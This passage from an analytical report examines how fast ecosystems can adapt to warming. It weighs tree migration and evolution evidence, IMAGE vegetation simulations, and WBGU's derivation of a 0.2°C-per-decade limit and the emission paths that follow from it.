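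The figure of 80 to 90 metres is the lowest speed consistent with the evidence, not a measured maximum. Red maple is also hard to compare with the pollen record, which often doesn't separate it from other maples. The result may not hold elsewhere, because genetic studies in Europe broadly agree with the pollen evidence there. Still, the result casts doubt on some of the most widely cited migration rates in North America. Roberts and Hamann (2016) likewise warn that undetected ice-age populations could make estimates from fossils too high.

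### Migration through today's landscape

Trees now have to cross farmland, roads and cities. Davis thought they would spread less efficiently than in the past because people had destroyed many of the outlying colonies from which a species could advance, and logging had left fewer trees to produce seed. She was even more worried about woodland herbs, whose seeds travel less well than tree seeds.

*Assessing the ability of plants to respond to climatic change through distribution shifts* gives typical past migration rates of 15 to 50 km per century, but a simulation that included habitat loss and fragmented forest produced a maximum of only 1 to 10 km per century. Warming could shift the areas that suit some plants by up to 800 km in a century.

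The table converts each estimate into a critical rate, using 100 to 150 km per degree throughout.

| Evidence | Migration rate (km per century) | Critical rate (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest trees in the pollen record | 100 | 0.07–0.1 |
| Typical range from pollen (Clark and colleagues) | 15–50 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Beech and hemlock, from pollen (Davis) | 20–25 | 0.013–0.025 |
| Beech and red maple, from DNA (McLachlan and colleagues) | 8–9 | 0.005–0.009 |
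| Simulated spread through fragmented forest | 1–10 | 0.0007–0.01 |

Only the fastest trees could keep up with warming of nearly 0.1°C per decade. For the rest, the limit would have to be lower, from 0.05°C to less than 0.001°C per decade. The DNA-based critical rates for beech and red maple are below even the 0.03 to 0.06°C per decade at which the world warmed over the century before 1990.

In 1990, the IPCC expected climate zones to shift faster than trees could migrate. It cited research suggesting that 1°C of warming by about 2000 could move climate zones in North America by 2.5° of latitude, or nearly 280 km. Elm, whose seeds disperse well, might advance by only 5 km in that time and by 17 km by the mid-2020s. In northern Eurasia, according to the same research, only birch, a pioneer that quickly colonises open ground, was likely to spread 1 km a year.

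### Range shifts observed so far

Many species have already moved. *Rapid Range Shifts of Species Associated with High Levels of Climate Warming* (Chen et al., 2011) combined earlier studies and estimated a median shift of 16.9 km per decade towards the poles and 11 metres per decade uphill. If temperature falls by 1°C every 100 to 150 km towards the poles, the poleward shift is enough to follow warming of 0.11 to 0.17°C per decade. The uphill shift is enough to follow only about 0.07°C per decade, although moving uphill should be the easier way to stay cool.

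These figures are better evidence that species respond to warming than of how fast they can move. A butterfly that needs to move only 17 km in a decade may be able to move 50 km. The combined studies also included many animals, such as birds and insects, that can travel much further in a year than a tree's seeds usually do. Chen and colleagues also found large differences between species, so the median doesn't show the many that lagged behind.

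In *Mechanisms, detection and impacts of species redistributions under climate change* (2024), Lawlor and colleagues reviewed a large database of range shifts and found that 59% were in the direction expected from warming. Many species had therefore stayed where they were or moved the other way. Rainfall, land use and competition also affect where a species can live, so some of these cases may not mean that the species was unable to keep up with warming.

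For trees, the evidence of migration is weaker still. R&D World's *More than half of eastern U.S. tree species* describes a study of 92 species in more than 43,000 forest plots across 31 states. Warm zones had moved up to 100 km north in parts of the region, but the researchers found no consistent sign that trees had spread most where the climate had changed most. The trees' response didn't seem to depend on seed size or how the seeds travelled.

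One of the researchers, James Clark, said the results did not inspire confidence that trees were tracking the change. Clark also worked on Reid's paradox and on the DNA study, so these three lines of evidence are not fully independent, although they use very different data. A few decades is also less than one generation for many trees. The plots could miss the start of a migration, especially one that depends on the rare seeds that travel long distances.

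### The critical rate for evolution

A species that cannot move fast enough may still evolve. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande calculated a limit on how fast this can happen in *Evolution and extinction in response to environmental change* (1993). The simplified version below follows one heritable trait, such as the temperature at which a plant grows best.

Individuals differ in this trait, and the standard deviation measures by how much. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average. The model uses this spread as its unit, so the total variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals 1. As the climate warms, the best value of the trait moves by k units per generation. Three other quantities determine whether the population can follow:

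- G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation that offspring can inherit. G = 0.5 means half of it.
- r is the maximum growth rate per generation of a population perfectly suited to its climate. With r = 0.5, the population grows by a factor of about 1.65 each generation.
- V is the width of stabilising selection, which favours individuals near the best value. A large V means that survival and reproduction decline only slowly as individuals depart from it.

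If the population's average lags behind the best value by L units, selection moves the average forward by G × L/V in each generation. The further behind it is, the faster it evolves. The lag stops growing when evolution matches the movement of the best value:

G × L/V = k, so L = k × V/G

Lagging behind also has a cost. It reduces the population's growth rate by L²/(2V), because more individuals die or fail to reproduce. The population can persist only if this cost is no greater than r, which means that L cannot exceed √(2rV). Putting this largest survivable lag into the first equation gives

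critical rate = G × √(2r/V)

With G = 0.5, r = 0.5 and V = 20, the critical rate is about 0.11 standard deviations per generation. In this model, the lag would eventually level off at any steady rate of change. Above the critical rate, however, the population dies out before then because the lag grows too large to survive.

In 1995, Reinhard Bürger and Lynch tested a more detailed version of the theory against simulated populations and found good agreement. They concluded that populations could typically sustain a change of about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, close to the result above, but that the limit might be as low as 0.01.

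The formula helps explain why the critical rate could be so much lower. The rate is proportional to the heritable variation, G, so if only a tenth of the variation is heritable instead of half, the rate falls from 0.11 to 0.02. Halving the growth rate, r, lowers it by only 30%. Chance changes in small populations and random swings in the weather, which the simplified version leaves out, would lower it further.

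Fast warming may also reduce G. Walters et al. (2019) explain that new mutations can supply enough variation for evolution to continue when the environment changes slowly, but that a population facing faster change has to rely on the variation it already has, which may sustain evolution only for a short or medium time. A formula with a constant G is therefore too optimistic if warming is fast and lasts for many generations.

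In other respects, it may be too pessimistic. Individuals can adjust during their lives, for example by coming into leaf earlier in a warm spring. If such adjustments offset half of the warming, the population has to evolve in response to only the other half, so the critical rate doubles. Pollen blown in from warmer places can also bring useful genes to a population of trees.

### Why generation time matters

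The model counts time in generations, so its limit has to be converted before it can be compared with a warming rate of 0.1°C per decade. For illustration, we assume that one standard deviation of the trait corresponds to 1°C, though real species will differ.

An insect population with one generation a year could then evolve fast enough to follow 0.11°C of warming per year, or 1.1°C per decade, which is four times the present rate of human-induced warming. A tree population that differs only in taking thirty years to reproduce could follow 0.11°C every thirty years, or less than 0.04°C per decade, which is about a seventh of the present rate.

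Trees can partly make up for slow reproduction by producing many seeds. Red maple can reproduce at about ten years old, and the spread inferred in the DNA study would have required about a thousand offspring per adult. These numbers give a critical rate of about 0.4°C per decade, faster than present warming. But that many offspring would survive only in near-empty habitat, and McLachlan and colleagues thought the number might be too high even for a period of rapid growth. In an established forest, where most seedlings die in the shade of older trees, the critical rate would be much lower.

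Walters et al. describe the fear that only the most numerous, fertile and short-lived organisms will be able to evolve fast enough. In the model, these traits help because large populations keep more genetic variance, fertile ones can withstand a larger lag, and short-lived organisms get more generations per degree of warming.

Long generations also delay the damage. With the original values, the lag takes on the order of forty generations to approach its final size, which is forty years for the insect and 1,200 years for the tree. If the climate warmed by 0.3°C per decade, about eight times the tree's critical rate, the tree population would start to shrink only after about 160 years and 4.7°C of warming, of which evolution would have made up for only about a quarter of a degree.

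Over the next century, such a tree's survival would therefore depend almost entirely on how much total warming it can tolerate. The rate would matter mainly over many centuries, because slower warming would give evolution time to help only on that timescale. This weakens the case for basing a rate limit on the evolution of trees, even though the formula gives a figure of the right size.

The pollen record is consistent with a small role for evolution. According to *How plants respond to climate change*, plants and other organisms usually responded to past climate change by migrating, and evolution played only a minor part.

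### Rates of evolution between species

In *Rates of projected climate change dramatically exceed past rates of climatic niche evolution among vertebrate species* (2013), Ignacio Quintero and John Wiens estimated rates of evolution from 17 dated family trees, without a model of selection. The trees covered more than 500 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. For pairs of closely related species, they divided the difference between the two species' current climates by the time since the species split. To match the warming projected for 2100, most groups would have to evolve more than 10,000 times as fast as they did in the past.

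This seems to contradict the model, in which a short-lived animal could keep up with present warming. The main objection to the comparison is that it divides a net difference by a very long time. If a species adapts to 5°C of warming and then to 5°C of cooling, it has adapted to 10°C of change in total, but comparing its start and end points shows no change. Over longer intervals, more of these reversals cancel out, so evolution appears slower.

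Many of these species also had no need to evolve quickly, because they could migrate to follow their preferred climate. They would live in similar climates today even if they had been capable of rapid evolution. For both reasons, the factor of 10,000 is a poor estimate of the fastest evolution possible over a century. It does show that large, lasting changes in the climate a species can live in have been rare, and that a forecast relying on them would need stronger evidence than the model's assumed values of G, r and V.

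### Which species should set the limit

In the migration estimates, the critical rate for trees on a plain ranges from less than 0.001 to 0.1°C per decade, though a species on a hillside can temporarily follow much faster warming. In the evolutionary model, it ranges from less than 0.04°C per decade for a slow-growing tree to over 1°C per decade for an insect. More research could narrow the range for a particular species, but much of the spread would remain even with perfect measurements because species and places differ.

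A single global limit therefore requires a decision about which species to protect. A limit low enough for the slowest trees would be below the rate at which the world was already warming before 1990, and almost any further warming would exceed it. Present warming would be well within a limit based on insects, but many forests would fall behind. A limit of 0.1°C per decade suits the fastest-migrating trees on flat land, and only if they can still move as freely as they did after the ice age.

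## How much of the world's vegetation keeps up at each warming rate

Researchers can estimate how much of the world's vegetation keeps up with each rate of warming. Governments can then base a global limit on how much loss they will accept, rather than on one chosen species. A group at the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and the Environment made such estimates in 1998, and two of its members made new ones in 2003 and 2004. They used IMAGE, a computer model that links emissions, climate, land use and vegetation. In their results, more vegetation falls behind at faster rates, but there is no threshold at 0.1°C per decade.

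### How IMAGE simulates a shift in vegetation

IMAGE divides the land into cells of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, each about 55 km from north to south. Every cell has its own climate, terrain and soil. To simulate a warmer world, the modellers take a regional pattern of change from a detailed climate model and scale it to the amount of global warming. If a cell warms 1.5 times as much as the global average in that pattern, 2°C of global warming makes it 3°C warmer.

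A vegetation model called BIOME then calculates each cell's frost, growing season and available moisture from the new climate, and checks which types of plant could live there. Together, those plant types make up one of 14 kinds of vegetation, such as tundra, savanna or boreal forest (the conifer forest of the far north). If this kind of vegetation differs from what the cell could support in 1990, the cell counts as affected.

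Up to this amount of warming, the speed makes no difference. *The safe landing approach* (Swart, Berk and colleagues, 1998) simulated two scenarios in which the world warmed by 1.3°C from 1990, one by 2050 and the other by 2100. In both, 23% of the vegetation was affected by the time warming reached 1.3°C.

Speed matters in the next step, when IMAGE adds delays. Seeds must reach the cell from the nearest place where the new plants grow, and the plants must then establish, mature and produce seed before they spread further. The delay is negligible where desert replaces other vegetation, less than 20 years for grass and shrubs, and much more than 20 years for forests. Until the new vegetation arrives, the cell probably holds a degraded version of the old vegetation, and the modellers call it non-adapted.

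Forests in IMAGE spread by up to 100 km per century, according to Leemans and Eickhout. This is as fast as the fastest trees in the pollen record. At that speed, trees need about 55 years to cross one cell and 165 years to cross three. At the speed Davis found for beech and hemlock, they would need more than two centuries to cross one cell.

The simulated decline is partly the result of Leemans and Eickhout's own judgement. They acknowledge that there was little data or theory on how quickly one kind of vegetation replaces another. Some researchers had argued that rapid warming would kill vegetation over large areas and release its carbon almost at once. Leemans and Eickhout thought this exaggerated, so they made each cell change gradually from the old vegetation to the new.

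### The 1998 scenarios

Swart and colleagues compared eight scenarios. Two were baselines without climate policy. In four, the concentration of carbon dioxide stabilised at between 350 and 650 parts per million (ppm), and in two, global emissions fell by 1% or 2% a year from 1990. The table shows how quickly half of the affected vegetation adapted in each. The averages for 1990–2100 were calculated later from the published temperatures.

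| Scenario | Warming per decade, 1990–2050 | Warming per decade, 1990–2100 | Vegetation affected by 2100 | Year when half of it has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline C | 0.29°C | 0.31°C | 46% | after 2100 |
| Baseline A | 0.25°C | 0.25°C | 41% | after 2100 |
| 650 ppm | 0.21°C | 0.18°C | 32% | 2070 |
| 550 ppm | 0.19°C | 0.15°C | 28% | 2055 |
| 450 ppm | 0.17°C | 0.12°C | 23% | 2050 |
| 350 ppm | 0.12°C | 0.06°C | 16% | 2045 |
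| Emissions fall 1% a year | 0.04°C | 0.03°C | 8% | 2030 |
| Emissions fall 2% a year | 0.00°C | 0.00°C | 2% | 2025 |

According to Swart and colleagues, more than half of the affected ecosystems adapt before 2050 if warming stays below 0.1°C per decade. Adaptation takes considerably longer at 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade, and above 0.2°C it does not happen within the century. They added that only rates below 0.05°C per decade keep the overall impacts low.

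These bands fit the averages for the whole period to 2100, but not the averages to 2050. In the 350 ppm scenario, the world warmed by 0.12°C per decade until 2050, yet half of the affected vegetation had adapted by 2045. In the 650 ppm scenario, it warmed by slightly more than 0.2°C per decade over the same years, but half had adapted by 2070. A government using the bands would need to know which average they referred to.

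The apparent break at 0.2°C also has a simpler explanation than a biological limit. In the stabilisation scenarios, warming slows after 2050, which gives plants time to catch up. In the two baselines, warming speeds up slightly and affects new areas until 2100. If the modellers had stopped the baseline warming in 2050, more of the vegetation might have adapted by 2100.

### From affected area to unadapted area

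A scenario can have a low adaptation rate and still do little damage if few ecosystems need to adapt. Comparing the damage at different warming rates therefore requires the share of all ecosystems that are affected and fail to adapt. Leemans and Eickhout provide the numbers for this in their 2003 working paper and in *Another reason for concern* (2004), the journal article that followed.

They used a later version of IMAGE to study warming of 1, 2 and 3°C by 2100, which they treated as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3°C per decade. At 0.1°C per decade, 10.4% of the world's ecosystem area changes to another kind of vegetation. Half of that area adapts within the century, but only 36% of the affected forest does. At 0.3°C per decade, 21.9% of the area changes. Of that, 30% adapts within the century, but only 17% of the affected forest does.

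The unadapted share of all ecosystems is then

at 0.1°C per decade: 10.4% × 0.50 = 5.2%

at 0.3°C per decade: 21.9% × 0.70 = 15.3%

The affected area only doubles between the two rates. The unadapted area triples, because a smaller part of a larger area manages to adapt.

These shares differ widely between ecosystems. More than 90% of tropical forest and woodland keeps its present vegetation even with 3°C of warming. Wooded tundra, the thinly forested land between boreal forest and open tundra, keeps only 53% of its area with 1°C and 27% with 3°C, mostly because boreal forest replaces it. Cool conifer forest, such as Germany's Black Forest, loses 23% of its area with 1°C. If 64% of that area failed to adapt, as for affected forests in general, about 15% of all cool conifer forest would be left degraded. That is as large as the global share left degraded at three times the rate of warming.

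Nature reserves do worse than the rest of the land because many lie in sensitive regions. With 3°C of warming, half of them could no longer protect what they were set up to protect, according to Leemans and Eickhout. The reserves also adapt less well than ecosystems in general, even though the model treats them as part of continuous natural land.

The delays also postpone the benefits of warming. Leemans and Eickhout counted a shift as positive if it made land more useful to people, as when grassland replaces desert or forest replaces grassland. Positive shifts become more common in the model as warming increases. But people benefit from a new forest only once it has grown, and most of the new forests would not have grown by 2100. Even when Leemans and Eickhout continued the simulation beyond its first century without further warming, the adapted share rose only slowly.

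### Whether anything changes at 0.1°C

In the 2004 results, the share of ecosystems left unadapted is 5.2% at 0.1°C per decade and almost exactly three times as large at 0.3°C. Both figures fit a straight line from zero, at about 5% of all ecosystems for every 0.1°C per decade. If ecosystems could cope up to 0.1°C per decade and not beyond, the share would be close to zero up to that rate and then rise steeply. On the straight line, a century of warming at the present 0.27°C per decade would leave about 14% of ecosystems unadapted.

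Two points are too few to prove that the relationship is linear. The curve could bend below 0.1°C per decade or between 0.1 and 0.3°C, and Leemans and Eickhout could have looked for a bend by simulating more rates. The 1998 scenarios fill part of the gap. When the average rate doubles from 0.06 to 0.12°C per decade, the year when half of the affected vegetation has adapted moves from 2045 to 2050, which doesn't look like a threshold.

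In *Limits to warming* (2005), the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL reported that the effects on ecosystems grow as the world warms and that "there seems to be no threshold effect". PBL wrote this interim evaluation for a parliamentary committee that wanted information for discussions of the 2°C target. It suggested that avoiding the loss of any valuable ecosystem of substantial size would mean limiting warming to between 1 and 2°C. Because the damage increases gradually, that limit depends on which losses people consider unacceptable.

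The agency did not test rates, so its finding supports the one from IMAGE only by analogy. The IPCC addressed rates more directly in 2007, when it noted that later research had "qualitatively" confirmed the AGGG's view that the rate of change affects the level of risk. This supports a limit on the rate but does not establish its value.

A government could still choose 0.1°C per decade because it would accept unadapted vegetation on at most 5% of the land. It would be choosing how much damage to accept, and another government could just as reasonably choose 2% or 10%. On the straight line, those limits would allow warming of about 0.04 or 0.2°C per decade.

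### The claim about 0.4°C per decade

In 2007, CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, issued a release reporting the same two results, that 5% of ecosystems cannot adapt to warming of 0.1°C per decade and 15% cannot adapt to 0.3°C. CICERO added that all ecosystems would be quickly destroyed above 0.4°C per decade.

The multiplication above confirms the first two figures but not the third claim, and Leemans and Eickhout simulated nothing faster than 0.3°C per decade. They mentioned 0.4°C per decade only in their example of 2°C of warming within 50 years. In 2003 they thought that "most" ecosystems would probably deteriorate rapidly at that rate, and in 2004 they changed this to "many". In CICERO's version, all ecosystems are destroyed at that rate.

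IMAGE would be unlikely to produce such a result even at 0.4°C per decade. Each extra degree of warming added about 6 percentage points to the affected area, so 4°C by 2100 would affect about 28%. Even if none of that area adapted, 72% of the world's ecosystems would still have a suitable climate. The 1998 version of the model projected larger effects, but 3.4°C of warming still affected less than half of all vegetation. Fires, pests and droughts could do damage that the model does not simulate, but CICERO would need separate evidence that they would destroy everything.

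The North Sea warmed at about this speed between 1977 and 2001, by 1.05°C in total, or 0.44°C per decade. John Lanchbery of the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds describes the case in a chapter of *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (Schellnhuber, Cramer and colleagues, 2006). The mix of plankton changed from about 1986, and sandeels, the small fish that many seabirds eat, later declined. In 2004, Shetland's 24,000 pairs of Arctic terns and more than 16,000 pairs of kittiwakes probably raised almost no chicks.

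Lanchbery thought warming had likely played a significant part, although researchers were still investigating the cause and his figures were provisional. The case shows severe disruption within 25 years, but the North Sea still had an ecosystem. A single sea is also weak evidence about forests, because plankton reproduce quickly and drift with the currents and so can respond to warming far sooner than trees.

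### The proposal for 0.05°C per decade

In their 2004 report for WWF, Leemans and van Vliet took the limit of 0.05°C per decade from Swart and colleagues, who included Leemans. Van Vliet and Leemans also argued, in the title of their chapter in the book edited by Schellnhuber and colleagues, that rapid responses by species "require stringent climate protection targets".

The figure of 0.05°C per decade is approximate, because none of the 1998 scenarios had that average rate. With emissions falling by 1% a year, warming to 2100 averaged 0.03°C per decade and affected 8% of vegetation. In the next scenario, 350 ppm, it averaged 0.06°C per decade and affected 16%. For the period to 2050, the gap between the rates is wider, from 0.04 to 0.12°C per decade. Any boundary within those gaps would fit the data equally well.

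The low impacts below 0.05°C per decade also result more from how much the world warmed than from how fast. In the two scenarios with falling emissions, the world was at most 0.3°C warmer in 2100 than in 1990, so few cells needed new vegetation. Warming of 0.05°C per decade would reach 2°C after four centuries. In the 1998 version of IMAGE, 2°C of warming affected 32% of vegetation, although plants would have much longer to adapt if the warming took four centuries.

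The meaning of the 0.05°C figure changed as the researchers reused it. Swart and colleagues linked it to low overall impacts, using results for all vegetation together. Leemans and Eickhout later described it as the rate below which most forests could adapt, and Leemans and van Vliet described it as the rate above which ecosystems such as forests have a strongly limited capacity to adapt. The 2004 results give some reason to doubt that 0.05°C would be slow enough for most forests. The adapted share of affected forest rises from 17% at 0.3°C to 36% at 0.1°C. If it keeps rising at the same pace as warming slows, it reaches only about 41% at 0.05°C. The share may rise faster at low rates, but neither set of results shows that it does.

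Leemans and van Vliet also had an argument for a stricter limit that did not depend on IMAGE. After 0.7°C of warming, the two researchers found that plants and animals had already responded more strongly than expected. They thought extreme weather was the reason, because a small change in the average can bring many more heatwaves, droughts and downpours. One of their examples was the mountain pine beetle, which had spread over millions of hectares in North America. If they are right, a model driven by average climate underestimates the damage at every rate. That is a reason to set a lower limit, but it does not support 0.05°C in particular.

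They also pointed out that warming had already exceeded 0.05°C per decade in the 20th century. Human-induced warming is now more than five times that rate, so meeting the limit would require warming to stop almost completely.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Swart and colleagues warned that their results could be too optimistic because they left out natural and human barriers to migration. In IMAGE, a forest spreads across farmland and roads as easily as across wild land. The migration studies' simulation of fragmented forest gave speeds of 1 to 10 km per century, at most a tenth of the fastest spread in IMAGE. At those speeds, trees would need more than 500 years to cross one cell, so most of the forest that adapts in the model would fail to adapt, except close to existing forest.

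The model also moves each kind of vegetation as a single unit. In real ecosystems, some species are near the edge of their range and others near the middle, so warming pushes some to move while others can stay. Lanchbery expected hardy, opportunistic species to move fastest and do best, which would change the ecosystem's composition. A cell that IMAGE counts as adapted boreal forest might therefore have the right kind of trees but lack many of the insects, birds and herbs that normally live among them.

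Other simplifications understate how much vegetation can keep up. A cell 55 km across can contain hills, valleys and shaded slopes where plants may find a suitable climate without leaving the cell. People can also speed up migration by planting trees or bringing in species from elsewhere, although that would no longer count as natural adaptation.

Leemans and Eickhout's rates are averages over a century, which hide any periods of faster warming. Their scenarios also raise the rate and the total warming together, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the extra damage at 0.3°C per decade comes from faster warming and how much from the additional 2°C. They could have separated the two effects by simulating the same total warming over 50, 100 and 200 years.

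Leemans and Eickhout tested several patterns of regional climate change, taken from different climate models. The affected area ranged only from 10.2 to 10.5% with 1°C of warming and from 21.1 to 23.5% with 3°C. The results differed much more between the two versions of IMAGE. With 2°C of warming, 32% of vegetation was affected in the 1998 version and 15.9% in the later one. Swart and colleagues found that up to 70% of the affected vegetation could still be unadapted in 2100. If that applies to their fastest scenario, about 32% of all vegetation would be unadapted at 0.31°C per decade, twice the 15.3% from the later version at nearly the same rate.

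The two studies may not have measured exactly the same thing, but the twofold difference between versions of one model is a more realistic guide to the uncertainty than the narrow range across climate patterns. On that basis, perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's ecosystems would not adapt to warming of 0.1°C per decade, before allowing for roads, farms and extreme weather.

Newer vegetation models could replace IMAGE's fixed delays by simulating how plants grow, compete and die from year to year. This would give a better estimate of how long a young forest takes to mature. Modellers would still need to know how far seeds travel and whether they land on open ground, which is where the evidence for trees conflicts most.

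## Turning a warming rate into limits on emissions

Governments can control emissions but not the rate of warming itself, which depends on all the greenhouse gas that has built up in the air. To use a limit of 0.1 or 0.2°C per decade in negotiations, they needed to know how much the world could emit without exceeding it. Between 1995 and 1999, a German group and a Dutch group developed ways to calculate this.

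Most earlier calculations started from assumptions about population and economic growth, then estimated the resulting emissions and warming. This method can show that a particular future is unacceptable, but not how much the world may emit. The two groups instead chose limits on climate change and on how fast emissions could fall, then looked for the emission paths that stayed within them.

### A temperature window from past climates

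The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) is a group of natural and social scientists who advise the federal government. It described its method in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the climate convention's first conference of member countries, which opened in Berlin that March.

The council started from two principles, the "preservation of Creation" and the avoidance of unacceptable costs, and used the first to limit temperature. Today's ecosystems took shape during the ice ages and warm periods of the recent geological past, so the council expected drastic changes if the global temperature left the range of that period. The global average had been lowest in the last ice age, at 10.4°C, and highest in the warm period before it, at 16.1°C. Extending this range by half a degree at each end gave a window of 9.9 to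 16.6°C. The average was then 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming.

*The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) puts the pre-industrial temperature at 14.6°C, so the ceiling was 2°C above it. Without the extra half degree, the ceiling would have been only 1.5°C above. The council made the window generous to avoid exaggerating the need for emissions cuts, but it did not explain why it chose half a degree.

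The range of past temperatures gives no information about a safe speed, so the council needed a separate limit on the rate.

### Where the 0.2°C limit came from

The council derived that limit from its second principle. Economists thought that climate damage and adaptation costing 3 to 5% of world economic output every year for decades would seriously disrupt society. The council took 5% as the most that society could bear. For comparison, western Germany was then transferring about 5% of national output to the east each year.

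The council then looked for the rate of warming that would cost that much. Most published estimates put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1 to 2% of world output. In the climate models the council used, such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade. But the estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, and the ways climate change might worsen other problems, such as soil degradation. Allowing for these, the council judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade could cost the full 5%.

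WBGU openly called this link between rate and cost an "educated guess", and the limit depends heavily on it. The council assumed that costs rise with the square of the warming rate. If 0.2°C per decade cost only the published 1 to 2%, the same formula would put the 5% limit at 0.32 to 0.45°C per decade. If the council had kept its own cost estimate but considered only 3% bearable, the limit would have been about 0.15°C. (These are later calculations with the council's formula.)

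The published estimates were also a poor basis for limiting the rate of warming. They gave the cost of having twice as much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and that cost depends largely on how far the climate has changed. The council spread that change over time to get a rate, then attributed the whole cost to the rate.

The council used ecology only as a cross-check. It wrote that ecosystems would probably have trouble adapting to more than 0.1°C per decade, citing the Bundestag's Enquete Commission. It added that assuming twice the usual resilience gives 0.2°C, so its limit would make sense even without the economic argument. But it gave no evidence for doubling the resilience. Doubling the rate also doubles the unadapted area on the straight line through the IMAGE results.

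Petschel-Held and colleagues confirm that the limit was economic. They mention the ecological limits that the AGGG and the Enquete Commission had proposed, but describe 0.2°C as an "expert evaluation" of the economic effects. Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber, a co-author, had been on the council in 1995, so this is a first-hand account. In 2001, the IPCC's *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches* attributed both of the council's limits to "geohistorical arguments", but only the temperature ceiling was based on them.

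### Why the permitted rate shrinks near the ceiling

The limit of 0.2°C per decade applied only while the global temperature was more than 1°C below the ceiling. WBGU assumed that species and societies would find each further change harder to cope with as the temperature neared the ceiling. It compared this to a fever, in which each further rise in body temperature does more harm than the last.

In the council's formula, the cost of warming is divided by the distance to the ceiling. If W is the warming above the pre-industrial temperature in °C, then for W between 1 and 2

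cost = 5% × (rate / 0.2)² / (2 − W)

Setting the cost at its maximum of 5% and solving for the rate gives

permitted rate = 0.2 × √(2 − W)

| Warming above pre-industrial | Permitted rate per decade |
|---|---|
| up to 1°C | 0.20°C |
| 1.5°C | 0.14°C |
| 1.75°C | 0.10°C |
| 1.9°C | 0.06°C |
| 2°C | 0 |

At these rates, the last degree of warming takes a hundred years, twice as long as at a constant 0.2°C per decade. Warming also slows before it reaches the ceiling, so it doesn't have to stop abruptly. Human-induced warming is now 1.37°C, for which the formula gives a limit of about 0.16°C per decade. The actual rate is 0.27°C per decade.

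Adaptation plausibly gets harder as the world warms, but the council had no data on how quickly, so it chose the simplest formula with roughly the right shape. The formula bends sharply at 1°C, where the permitted rate of warming starts to fall. Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated the path that emits as much as the window allows. When warming reaches 1°C on this path, emissions drop by a quarter in one year, from 8.5 billion tonnes of carbon in 2010 to 6.3 billion in 2011. A more gradual bend would have spread the drop over several years.

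### How a rate limit restricts emissions

To translate the window into emissions, the council used a simplified model of the climate and the carbon cycle from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. With the values that Petschel-Held and colleagues published, the rate of warming in °C per decade is

rate = 0.87 × ln(C / 290) − 0.17 × W

where ln is the natural logarithm, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm) and 290 ppm is its pre-industrial value. The first term grows as carbon dioxide builds up. The second slows the warming as the temperature catches up with the concentration.

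In 1995, the concentration was 360 ppm and the world had warmed by 0.7°C, which gives a rate of 0.07°C per decade. The concentration would have had to be about 418 ppm for the rate to reach 0.2°C per decade that year. A rate target thus caps the concentration at every moment, including the present, while a level target mainly restricts where it ends up. In this model, the final concentration for 2°C is 429 ppm, but the concentration can rise to 460 ppm on the way without breaking either limit.

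The gap between 360 and 418 ppm was equivalent to about 125 billion tonnes of carbon, or sixteen years of emissions at the time. When Petschel-Held and colleagues looked for the path with the highest total emissions, the solution was to emit all of this carbon at once, which they called unrealistic. Limits on climate change don't produce a usable plan on their own, because they don't restrict how abruptly emissions may rise or fall.

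The limit may also have been harder to meet than the model suggested. According to Swart and colleagues, the observed rate of warming in the 1970s and 1980s was 0.13°C per decade, almost twice the model's starting rate, which left much less room below a limit of 0.2°C per decade.

### Waiting or starting early

WBGU calculated that total future carbon dioxide emissions had to stay below about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, or perhaps 2,000 billion with other plausible model values. Emissions therefore had to fall almost to zero over several centuries on any path. The council found that the path could vary considerably, and it compared two possible paths.

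On the first path, emissions would keep growing as before, each year by 1.7% of their 1994 level, and the world would reach the edge of the window in less than thirty years. Emissions would then have to fall by about 40% within a few years, which the council considered neither feasible nor desirable. On the second path, growth would end within about five years, and emissions would then fall by almost 1% a year until 2155 and more slowly after that.

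Over 200 years, the first path allowed 820 billion tonnes of carbon and the second 802 billion. Waiting would have allowed only 2% more emissions and required a very abrupt cut. The council recommended the second path, partly because a constant annual reduction would let governments and companies plan ahead.

The council had expected growing emissions to stay within the window for most of the period to 2025, but the rate of warming passed 0.2°C per decade sooner. Forster and colleagues put the human-induced rate at 0.26°C per decade for 2010–2019. One likely reason for the difference is that the council's calculation covered only carbon dioxide and left out methane and other greenhouse gases. The council called the exercise a "Gedankenexperiment", a thought experiment, in its English summary, *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995).

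The council also had to decide who would make the cuts. Industrialised countries then emitted 6.1 of the world's 7.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The council assumed that only they would reduce emissions while developing countries stayed at 1.5 billion tonnes, though it thought fairness required giving developing countries room to grow. WBGU (1997) recommended emissions per person as the basic standard for dividing obligations, which meant industrialised countries could emit much less.

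### Tolerable windows and the speed of cuts

Petschel-Held and colleagues turned the council's calculation into a general method, the tolerable windows approach. Decision-makers specify limits that no policy may break, and researchers work out which policies stay within all of them. Some limits concern physical systems, such as a limit meant to prevent a collapse of the Atlantic's deep-water circulation, while others, such as a minimum food supply per person, express values.

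Ordinary cost-benefit analysis finds the policy with the best overall result, but it first has to express lost species, lives and money in one unit. This method avoids that step, which is an advantage because people who disagree about the value of a species may still agree that a certain loss is too much. Petschel-Held and colleagues thought environmental treaties usually came about through this kind of agreement, and gave the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example.

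A fixed limit, unlike Vellinga and Swart's traffic light, cannot show risk increasing gradually. Petschel-Held and colleagues admitted that such a limit makes economic sense only if costs rise extremely fast beyond it. A collapse of ocean circulation might cause such a jump, but the IMAGE simulations showed none for ecosystems at any particular rate of warming.

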